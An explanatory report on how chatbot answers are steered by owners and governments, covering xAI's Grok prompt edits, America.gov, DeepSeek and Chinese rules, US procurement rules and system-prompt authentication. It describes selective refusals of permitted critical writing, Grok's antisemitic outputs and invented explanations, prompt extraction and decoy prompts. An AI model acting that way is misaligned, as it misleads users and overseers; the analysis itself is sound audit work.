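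That evidence connects the edit to Musk's opinions but doesn't show that he ordered it. xAI never named the person responsible. Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, but Platformer warns that chatbots invent such explanations. An owner would also have little need to get around his own company's review. But an employee can steer a model for the owner without an order, by guessing what the owner would like. xAI's explanations in February and May both leave that possibility open.

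The May edit also shows why auditors should measure which subjects a model raises as well as the positions it takes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes a reply in which Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had described it as "imagined". The edit had made Grok bring up the claim without making it agree with Musk.

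### One answer from complaint to change

Musk's role is much clearer in a dispute about political violence. On 14 June 2025, hours after a gunman killed a Minnesota legislator and her husband, he wrote that "the far left is murderously violent". Three days later, a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025), Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly, but noted that definitions vary and biased reporting may distort the picture. Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and added, "Working on it."

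Another user asked whether Grok agreed with him. Grok didn't fully agree, citing 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. It attributed these figures to academic and think-tank research, but they are its own summary and need checking.

On 21 June, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that holiday weekend, the company added two instructions to the published prompt, one to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and one not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as they are well substantiated.

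The Decoder reports that The New York Times later asked Grok the question about violence under the prompts of 16 May and 6 July. Grok declined to choose a side "without neutral statistics" under the May prompt, but under the July prompt it answered that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents.

The new answer is plausible under some definitions of political violence, since counting property damage during the 2020 protests produces more left-wing incidents than counting killings. But the new instructions included no better definition and no new data, and Musk cited no figures in his complaint. The Decoder notes that several studies support the claim that right-wing violence has been deadlier. The edit therefore moved the answer towards an opinion Musk had already published, with no visible gain in accuracy. It seems unlikely that he would have demanded a fix in the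 same way if Grok had wrongly blamed the right. Among Grok's political answers, this is the strongest case for steering.

Still, the complaint may not have caused the edit. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI had already warned Grok, in an update two months earlier, not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. xAI was moving in this direction before the argument about violence, so the complaint is better evidence of what the owner wanted than of how the wording came about.

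The answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation changed faster, but the cause of the change is harder to trace. The Daily Beast's *Musk Is Already Raging at His 'Idiotic' New-and-Improved AI Chatbot* (2025) noted that Musk had named declining birthrates, Democratic state judges and empathy as the biggest threats. Grok's new answer, low fertility, matched the first of these. The instructions reported for 11 July tell Grok to be more independent and to distrust the mainstream media, but don't mention fertility. xAI may have used another instruction. Or Grok 4, which sometimes searched Musk's posts at the time, may have picked up the answer there without anyone at xAI choosing it.

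### The July reversals

Grok's notorious antisemitic posts in July came between two deliberate edits to its prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's account of the posts, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes the reversal that followed.

| Date in July 2025 | Change | What followed | Source |
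|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July (7 July in one report) | New lines on biased media and "politically incorrect" claims | Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific | A software update brought back old instructions | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler, until xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours | Engadget |
| After the posts | xAI rolled back the "politically incorrect" prompt | Answers moved sharply left, then back within days | heise online |
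| 11 July | New instructions not to trust mainstream media blindly | Grok went from "potentially infinite" genders to two | The Decoder |
| 15 July | xAI restored an earlier prompt | The prompt again allowed "politically incorrect" answers | The Decoder |

xAI blamed the posts on the old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. According to the company, these lines made Grok go along with extremist users. Musk gave a similar explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

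Some of the evidence supports this account. In Czopek's timeline, Grok began disowning the posts at about 6 pm on the US East Coast, which is sixteen hours after 11 pm Pacific. Users had also provoked some of the worst replies. However, Engadget reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references unprompted, which compliance with users doesn't explain. In *14 posts tagged "grok"*, Willison found that the sentence about offending people was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts, although the company had promised in May to publish its prompts.

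The explanation may also overstate the prompt's role. Willison quotes the software developer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt wouldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Morrow and Eadicicco, in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, likewise trace the posts to xAI's training decisions. If they are right, the old instructions triggered a weakness already in the model.

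Grok's praise for Hitler embarrassed xAI and served no known sponsor, so stopping it was a correction. But xAI's explanation covers only the accident of 7 July. The company deliberately chose the instructions of 6 July, and it kept their aim. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that xAI removed the permission for "politically incorrect" claims from Grok 3 while Grok 4's prompt contained a similar one.

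### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 the New York Times published *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, a study of thousands of Grok's answers. New England Public Media (2025) discussed the study with Kate Conger, a Times technology reporter. The Times took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the API, adding one of xAI's earlier system prompts before each question. This let the reporters estimate the effect of a prompt from May or July without having saved any of Grok's answers from those months.

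By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to more than half of the questions to the right. About a third of all the answers, most of them on social issues, had moved to the left, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Grok still leaned left on social questions, and heise online reports that the gap between subject areas grew.

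These counts alone are weak evidence of a general push to the right. Of the 41 answers, at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten. The case for steering depends more on particular answers, such as the one about violence, and on the content of xAI's instructions.

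xAI may have had a political aim even though Grok's answers moved left on social questions. Musk's complaints about "woke" answers largely concern such questions, so the edits may have failed there. In the Times article, as quoted by eWeek, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said that Musk wants to control Grok but that it still criticizes him every day. An auditor who looks only at results will miss failed attempts at steering.

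The Decoder reports that xAI's business version, which ran without the public instructions, gave more neutral answers that resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. It concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. If both versions ran on the same weights, this is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the difference. It is less certain that the business version's answers were neutral. According to eWeek, the Times itself noted that most major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, lean left in studies of political questions. xAI could therefore reply that the business version shared this lean and that the instructions were removing it.

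Replayed prompts can't show what retraining did to Grok. Suppose that A(*w*, *p*) is the average position of the answers that a model with weights *w* gives under prompt *p*. The change that users saw between May and July was

A(*w*_July, *p*_July) − A(*w*_May, *p*_May).

A replay on one model measures

A(*w*, *p*_July) − A(*w*, *p*_May).

Because *w* is the same in both terms, the replay can't detect any difference between the May and July weights. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of these edits, and Musk had asked for new training material in June. Retraining could have moved the answers further right or cancelled part of the prompt's effect. The measured effect of the prompt also applies only to the model that the reporters used, since the same words might change another model's answers more or less. To isolate the effect of retraining, someone would have to run the same prompt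 on both the old model and the new one.

A replay can also leave out the surrounding posts and search results that shaped Grok's replies on X, along with any instructions that xAI didn't publish. This may help explain why Grok wouldn't choose a side on political violence in a replay with the May prompt but blamed the right in its live answer on 17 June. The prompt may also have changed in between, or the answers may vary from one attempt to the next.

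### Was xAI correcting an inherited bias?

Musk defends these edits by saying that Grok learned a left-wing bias from its training data. TechCentral reports that when the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained about "woke" answers, Musk replied that Grok had been trained on an internet "overrun with woke nonsense". In a post of 13 July 2025, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he added that the right "doesn't write very much". On this view, an instruction to distrust the media offsets a bias the model already had, and would be justified even if the owner had no political views.

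The claim about training data is reasonable. eWeek reports that researchers attribute chatbots' leftward lean partly to their data and partly to training methods that reward "kind and fair" responses. The Decoder mentions research in which Grok 2 leaned further left than ChatGPT. But other measurements suggest that xAI had less to correct. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) cites an early 2025 report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Gemini the least biased model, with Grok close behind. Platformer noted in May 2025 that Musk had shared research that put Grok closer to the political centre than its rivals. The following month he complained about single answers, which can't establish a general lean.

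Even if the lean was real, xAI's remedy only partly meets the criteria. The July instructions included defensible rules, such as requiring substantiated claims and, in the version Willison quotes, diverse sources "representing all parties". Applied consistently, those rules could make answers more accurate and balanced. However, the prompt singled out the media as biased and gave no matching warning about posts on X, another of Grok's sources. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes X as full of climate denial and conspiracy theories. On 15 July xAI did tell Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company, which counts in the remedy's favour because the rule goes against the sponsor's interest.

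The reversal test is harder for xAI to pass. The company quickly stopped the remarks about South Africa and the praise for Hitler, so it does fix right-leaning errors when they become scandals. A fairer comparison would be a right-leaning error that caused no scandal, similar to the left-leaning ones Musk complained about, but the published accounts of his interventions contain none. xAI also changed course within days when the rollback moved Grok's answers sharply left.

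xAI probably both corrected and steered Grok. Later versions did well in tests of balance by Stray and colleagues and by Anthropic, so xAI may have reduced a real lean through training. That wouldn't make the February instruction or the new answer on political violence a correction, because both protected the owner's reputation or opinions without improving the evidence behind Grok's answers.

xAI made the same case in early 2026 for a new model, Grok 4.20. A spokesperson told Miller that it was "the only non-woke AI in existence" and gave "evidence-based answers". Musk shared screenshots in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land and whether Trump is racist. Another post showed it answering "yes" when asked whether Trump was right to authorize a strike on Iran. ChatGPT answered "no" to the Iran question, so it took a side too, while Gemini and Claude declined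 to give a one-word answer.

These examples compare Grok with its competitors, so they can't show how xAI changed it from the previous version. A one-word answer to any of these questions will satisfy only one side, and Musk and other Grok supporters chose which results to share. Asking Grok 4.20 the same questions about a Democratic president would be a better test of whether xAI removed a political lean or replaced it with another.

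## What happens when a government dislikes a chatbot's answers?

Musk was able to have Grok changed because he owned the company that developed it. Governments seldom own AI developers, but they have other ways to influence a chatbot's answers. The US government runs its own chatbot and sets conditions on the models it buys, while China regulates what chatbots may tell the public.

### Two days of answers from America.gov

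President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about the federal government, on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and that the General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs it. The chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok, and its answers draw on about 29,000 government websites.

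Information on those websites contradicted the president. Weissert quotes an early answer that official federal sources did not show that widespread fraud changed the result of the 2020 election. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) summarizes a longer check by CNN's Daniel Dale. The chatbot gave Dale the certified result, 306 electoral votes for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump. It also answered that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025 and that official data did not support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment.

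The chatbot began refusing questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the 2020 election, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that it answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning but refused to that afternoon. By the evening, it was answering such questions again.

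On Wednesday, the chatbot's answers varied between users. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, describes asking at about 9:15 a.m. who had won in 2020. The chatbot replied that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results", and it gave similar replies about the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace. But it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won the election, and another colleague in Florida found that the response could depend on how the question was worded. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from the launch.

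Reports also conflict on how the chatbot answered questions about inflation. On Tuesday it rejected Trump's claim that he inherited the worst inflation in history, and on Wednesday Dale found that it would no longer answer. But *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on Wednesday it still contradicted the claim that the country had the "worst inflation ever" under Biden. The questions differed slightly, and the reporters may have asked them at different times of day.

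These reports document that the chatbot answered some factual questions accurately, then refused to answer them for some users, and later answered at least some of them again. The claim that somebody changed its settings to protect Trump is an inference. The headline of Weissert's article says the White House stopped the answers, but the article itself describes only how the answers changed. The Straits Times said it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted anything.

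The White House's statements confirm that officials planned changes, but not that they had made this one or why. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) dates the White House's reply to CNN to Tuesday, the day the refusals began. The White House told Axios that the site would continue to be updated to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The General Services Administration did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails.

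David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question may be so close to a model's limit for political content that the model sometimes answers it and sometimes doesn't. Gemini and Grok may also treat the same question differently. The site can store an answer and reuse it for up to two hours, so one user may receive an older answer than another.

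These explanations account well for the mixture of answers on Wednesday, but less well for the refusals that appeared on Tuesday after a morning of direct answers, so something probably did change. The change could have been a broad rule against political discussion, which would be normal on a government website and could block answers about election results by accident. Asking whether Bill Clinton had been impeached would have helped test this, because a refusal would have pointed to a general rule, while an answer would have made protection of Trump more likely.

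### How Chinese rules change a model

The Chinese government has already published what it expects of chatbots, so a developer can act before any official complains. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or encourages separatism. They also prohibit false information and call for more accurate answers, so a developer who retrains a model to comply may be correcting errors as well as steering it.

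A technical standard issued in February 2024 set tests for these duties. A developer must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and at most 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model that refused everything political would fail. This gives developers a reason to teach their models approved answers.

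Some Chinese companies have put filters around their models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes an early chatbot that asked users to "talk about something else" or restarted the chat window. Researchers can avoid such filters by downloading a model's weights. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* used this method to compare downloadable versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and other models with the versions that regulators had approved for use in China.

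Training also affects a chatbot's answers. Researchers who examined downloadable Qwen and DeepSeek models found an internal feature that they labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's answers have also changed from one release to the next. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) analyses tests by SpeechMap, a non-profit project that compares how models treat sensitive subjects. SpeechMap asked several Chinese models 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China, in Chinese, English and Finnish. An AI model then sorted the responses into complete answers, evasions and refusals.

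In Chinese, DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, gave complete answers to 52 percent of the 50 questions. R1, a model built on V3 and released in January 2025, completely answered 30 percent. R1-0528, the update released on 28 May, completely answered 2 percent. The test was small, but the drop from 15 complete answers to one between the two R1 versions is too large to put down to chance.

Most of the remaining answers from R1-0528 evaded the question without refusing to answer. When China Media Project asked about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, the new model's answer began with the claim that China's rights there are "well grounded in history and jurisprudence". The original R1's answer was detailed, although it leaned towards the official view. A developer might replace a detailed answer with an approved one to pass a test that penalizes both forbidden content and too many refusals.

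The English answers serve as a control, because a general increase in caution should have made complete answers rarer in every language. China Media Project found that R1-0528 was slightly more open in English than R1. But SpeechMap's developer, quoted in Wiggers (2025), *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds*, called the update "substantially" less permissive on contentious subjects. The two assessments may rest on different sets of questions. Even in English, both versions of R1 asserted that Arunachal Pradesh, a state administered by India, had belonged to China since ancient times.

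China Media Project attributes the change to government pressure that came with DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's chief executive met China's premier on 20 January 2025 and attended a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping in February. By the end of February, 72 local governments were adapting the company's models for public services. An updated V3 released soon afterwards was already more evasive than the original. In contrast, the international version of Manus, a less widely used product from a China-based company, discussed Tiananmen and criticism of Xi freely.

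This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has published an instruction from an official to DeepSeek. The content rules alone don't explain the timing, because they were already in force when DeepSeek released V3. Officials may have enforced them more strictly, or DeepSeek may have become more careful as it gained government users. Either way, the change looks like steering, even though DeepSeek was following published rules. The government wrote those rules, and the answers moved towards its positions, most plausibly because they were the government's.

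Models made outside China also avoid political subjects. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) used the six official UN languages to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They found widespread censorship, mostly tailored to each provider's domestic audience. DeepSeek is unusual because testers have compared several releases of its models on the same questions.

### Was R1 1776 a correction?

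In February 2025, three months before DeepSeek released R1-0528, the American search company Perplexity retrained the original R1 in the opposite direction. It called the result R1 1776, after the year of the US Declaration of Independence. DeepSeek had published R1's weights under a licence that allows changes, so Perplexity didn't need its cooperation.

According to Perplexity, human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. The company used the list to build a classifier that could recognize these topics in several languages, and ran it on its users' questions. It kept only questions that users had agreed to let it train on, removed those containing personal information, and ended up with about 40,000. It then collected factual answers, with the reasoning written out, and trained R1 on these examples.

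Perplexity tested the new model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects in several languages. Human raters and AI models judged whether the answers were evasive or sanitized. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 largely stopped avoiding the subjects and kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning. In one example, when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 recited China's position on Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed the likely effects on the company.

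These tests measure evasion better than accuracy, because a confident but false account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would not be evasive. Perplexity also chose the topics and the standard for a good answer. It had a commercial reason to report success, since many of its customers would have been uneasy about a Chinese model.

Restoring an accurate answer about events such as the Tiananmen killings is a correction, even if Perplexity stood to gain from it. Changes to answers about Taiwan's political status are harder to judge, because a model can stop repeating Beijing's position and still be one-sided, for instance by treating Washington's position as fact. Answers to disputed questions like this should set out the competing claims, and a check for Chinese censorship wouldn't show whether they do.

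The reversal test also leaves some doubt. Perplexity looked for subjects censored by one government, so its method could not have found evasions that favoured the United States. That was a reasonable choice for R1, whose known problem was Chinese censorship, and it doesn't make the new answers wrong. But it means the retraining can't support a claim that R1 1776 is generally unbiased. Perplexity published the new weights, so anyone with enough computing power can investigate further. For example, an auditor could ask both versions about police violence against protesters in China and in the United States, and check whether the American answers had changed too.

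### What the US government asks of the models it buys

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which uses the government's power as a customer. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets out how federal agencies must apply the order when they buy language models.

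The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer requests for facts and analysis truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a model may still follow an editorial line if the developer declares it.

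Agencies must request a minimum set of documents whenever they seek to buy a model. They may request more information if the planned use calls for it, as the memorandum suggests it might for models that serve the public.

| Information | When agencies request it | What it could reveal about an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, technical summaries, user guides and a way to report biased answers | Always | A general account of training and testing |
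| System prompts, and training that affects factual accuracy | If the agency wants more | Instructions like those xAI gave Grok |
| Bias tests and their methods, such as paired political questions | If the agency wants more | Unequal treatment of two sides |
| Changes made to comply with the regulations of other governments | If the agency wants more | Edits for China or a US state, but not for the federal government |
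| Filters, prompts or training added by a reseller | If the agency wants more | Changes that the original developer didn't make |

Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, but they should write the transparency requirements into the contract as conditions of eligibility and payment. This helps an agency terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. The rules apply to new contracts and, where feasible, existing ones, but not to national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers.

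This approach gives at least one customer information that outsiders usually lack. An agency that reads successive system prompts could notice an instruction to ignore criticism of a developer's owner. The Office of Management and Budget also advises agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. Those disclosures could expose edits made after a contract begins. A developer that knows an agency may inspect its prompts and bias tests has a reason not to make its model favour its owner or a foreign government. The principles would apply equally to a model that leaned right.

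The principles have a weakness, which is that the government that writes them also judges whether a model follows them. "Ideological dogmas" is vague, and the executive order's only example in its neutrality principle is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the Trump administration opposes. The memorandum repeats the principle without the example. A developer that wants federal contracts can't be sure how an official will interpret the phrase, so the safest course is to avoid answers the administration is known to dislike. If the developer sells the same weights to everybody, the public would get the altered answers too.

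Officials could get a vendor to change its model without terminating its contract or even threatening to. Giving the vendor a chance to correct a violation first protects it from sudden punishment, but the correction would still be a post-launch edit made at a government's request. A vendor might have to disclose a change it made to comply with Chinese or EU regulations, but the disclosures listed in the table don't include changes made to satisfy the U.S. federal government.

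Vendors also make the disclosures to agencies, and the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish them. They would be little help to someone investigating America.gov. If a government team wrote an instruction to refuse election questions, Google and xAI could disclose everything about Gemini and Grok without revealing it. The refusals also don't fit well with the truth-seeking principle, though a refusal isn't strictly untruthful.

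Requiring agencies to publish system prompts, bias tests and every request from an official to change a model's answers would preserve most of the benefit and reduce the danger. Some danger would remain because developers can guess what an administration wants. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, so a later administration with different political preferences is unlikely to apply it.

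### Slant that needs no edit

A model's answers can also match a government's wishes when nobody has changed the model for that government. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested in March 2026 whether ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were less willing to criticize governments that punish criticism. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through a trust.

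The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it named four targets, such as a leader, an office or the government as a whole. It made each of seven requests five times per target. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two involved violence. Excluding technical failures, the Board collected 13,524 answers.

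Models refused 14 percent of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. Refusal rates for opinions and violent material hardly differed between the two sets of places.

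Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59 percent about restrictive ones. It refused all five requests for flyers against each of Xi, the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king, sometimes with the explanation that it didn't write such material about any political leader, but it wrote all five against Trump and all five against King Charles. Llama 4 Maverick refused nothing about the permissive places and 30 percent about the restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast wrote critical material about everyone. The Board's published rates for several of the other models are inconsistent with one another, so those comparisons deserve less weight.

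The study queried the models in English through APIs, from an Australian internet address, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters switched off. So neither Australian law nor those filters caused the refusals. Some refusals nevertheless cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro's stated reason for declining to criticize the Thai king was that it could not violate Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

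The Board could not determine the cause. The pattern may come from training data, from safety training that makes models avoid answers that could put protesters at risk, or from deliberate restrictions. Answers to the opinion questions give some support to the safety-training explanation. When models advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57 percent of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive governments. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about it, against 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. Local law alone does not easily explain that difference. Training may have made the model more likely to refuse requests on subjects often described as sensitive.

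The evidence for influence through training data is more direct. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, of models trained on non-English text that governments had influenced. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it generally isn't considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots. A government that controls its newspapers for domestic reasons can apparently affect a foreign model years later without asking the model's developer for anything.

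A single measurement can't show whether a slant came from training data or from an edit made to please a government. Both DeepSeek models in the Board's study answered that people should not protest against Chinese authorities, which could result from deliberate training, censored source material or both. R1 and R1-0528, released four months apart, answered the same questions differently, which is stronger evidence of a deliberate change. The Board recommends that AI companies publish the requests they receive from governments and tell users when one has affected an answer. That would expose formal demands, but a company can't disclose a restriction its model picked up from training data unless the company tests for it.

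## What can a leaked or published system prompt prove?

A system prompt is among the most direct evidence of steering, provided that the text is genuine and the chatbot was using it. Readers can see at once whether it contains a line like the one that protected Musk and Trump in February 2025. Nobody can find a political instruction by reading a model's weights, even when anyone can download them, as with DeepSeek's models.

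### How system prompts become public

Some developers publish their system prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025, after the edit about South Africa. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

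xAI has since fallen behind. In September 2026 its GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed that the collection of Grok prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated three other projects that same September. Any later edit to Grok's instructions is therefore missing from it. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

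Anthropic now has a page for each model with dated versions of its system prompt. The page for Claude Haiku 4.5 has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026, so a reader can compare them line by line. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes an archive that makes these comparisons automatically. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

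Regulators may see system prompts that the public doesn't. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so other outsiders can use it only if somebody releases it.

Other prompts leak when users get chatbots to repeat their instructions or when companies expose them by accident, as xAI did when Grok's website revealed the prompts for several personas (404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*). Volunteers collect these prompts, and Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, found prompts for 88 commercial products in six public collections.

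### Is the text genuine?

A chatbot can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it processes before answering, and language models copy recent text very accurately. But their training data also includes many published and leaked prompts, so a model can invent a plausible one, with a name, a maker and a list of sensible rules, whether or not it was given a prompt.

A model can also repeat another model's prompt. In July 2025 a user got what seemed to be the instructions of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's Grok. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt by searching the web.

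Matching copies of a system prompt, obtained independently, are good evidence that the model didn't make it up, because an invented prompt would probably differ each time. In February 2023 Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, obtained the rules of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney. A second student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same list by another method, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

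Lin and colleagues measured agreement more systematically. For 50 of the 88 products, they found a copy in a second collection. They calculated the overlap between the two copies as 2*m*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of characters in each copy and *m* is the number that match. The overlap exceeded 70 percent for 22 of the 50 pairs, and eight pairs were nearly identical.

The lower scores understate how well the copies agree. One copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters and another had 237,000, because the second included the full descriptions of the model's tools. Even if the longer copy contained every character of the shorter one, the overlap score would be only 60 percent. Some pairs also came from different dates, which could lower their scores. High scores are not conclusive evidence of authenticity either, since one collection may have copied from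 another. The remaining 38 products had no second copy, so the evidence that their prompts are authentic comes from checks by the people who collected them.

Even if everyone who asks a model for its system prompt gets the same text, that text could be a decoy. In the Hacker News discussion *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, one participant suggested that a developer could instruct a model to reveal a false prompt and hide the real one. Willison replied that somebody would eventually uncover the trick, and that he had never seen an invented prompt fool people. This is fairly reassuring for a chatbot that thousands of people probe, but less so for one that hardly anybody tests.

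Observed behaviour can also help confirm that a published prompt is in use, if the behaviour is unusual enough. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model declines to draw Sonic, a copyrighted character, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, he got the axolotl. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Claude was very probably using this passage, unless it had learned the example in training. A polite answer would not have been evidence, because almost any prompt could produce one.

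The developer's confirmation is the best evidence of a system prompt's wording, especially when the wording is embarrassing. Nolan reported that xAI admitted the February 2025 instruction was real. The admission is convincing because the company had no obvious reason to make it if users had invented the text.

### What follows from swapping prompts?

Even a genuine instruction may not affect the model's answers. An auditor can test this by asking one model the same questions under two prompts, as the New York Times did with xAI's old prompts. Because the weights stay the same, the auditor can attribute any difference in the answers to the prompt. *Don't Change My View* used this method on a Grok 4 prompt rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook. If the two prompts differ in several lines, the auditor can measure only the combined effect of those lines. To measure the effect of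 a single line, the auditor has to remove only that line.

The inference depends on several assumptions:

- **The weights really are fixed.** A developer may update the model halfway through the test. Alternating the two prompts is safer than running one on Monday and the other on Friday.
- **Nothing else changes.** A chatbot with web search may find different pages an hour later. Turning search off solves this, but makes the test less like the product.
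- **The difference is larger than ordinary variation.** Models can answer the same question differently under the same prompt, so the auditor needs many runs of each question.
- **The auditor knows what else the model receives.** Text that the developer adds out of sight may change how the prompt works.

The last assumption is less safe than it seems. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's API even when his system prompt didn't mention it. The API was evidently adding its own text. xAI's published collection also included text that the company adds to the start of requests to Grok's API.

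If hidden text *h* is present while the auditor compares prompts *p*₁ and *p*₂, the measured effect is A(*w*, *h* + *p*₂) − A(*w*, *h* + *p*₁), in the notation used for the Grok replays. The swap still caused the difference, but its size may depend on *h*. For example, if *h* already instructs the model to give balanced answers, a second such instruction will change little. A model that seems to have no prompt may also have a hidden one, which is a reason not to treat the answers of xAI's business version as what its weights produce without a prompt.

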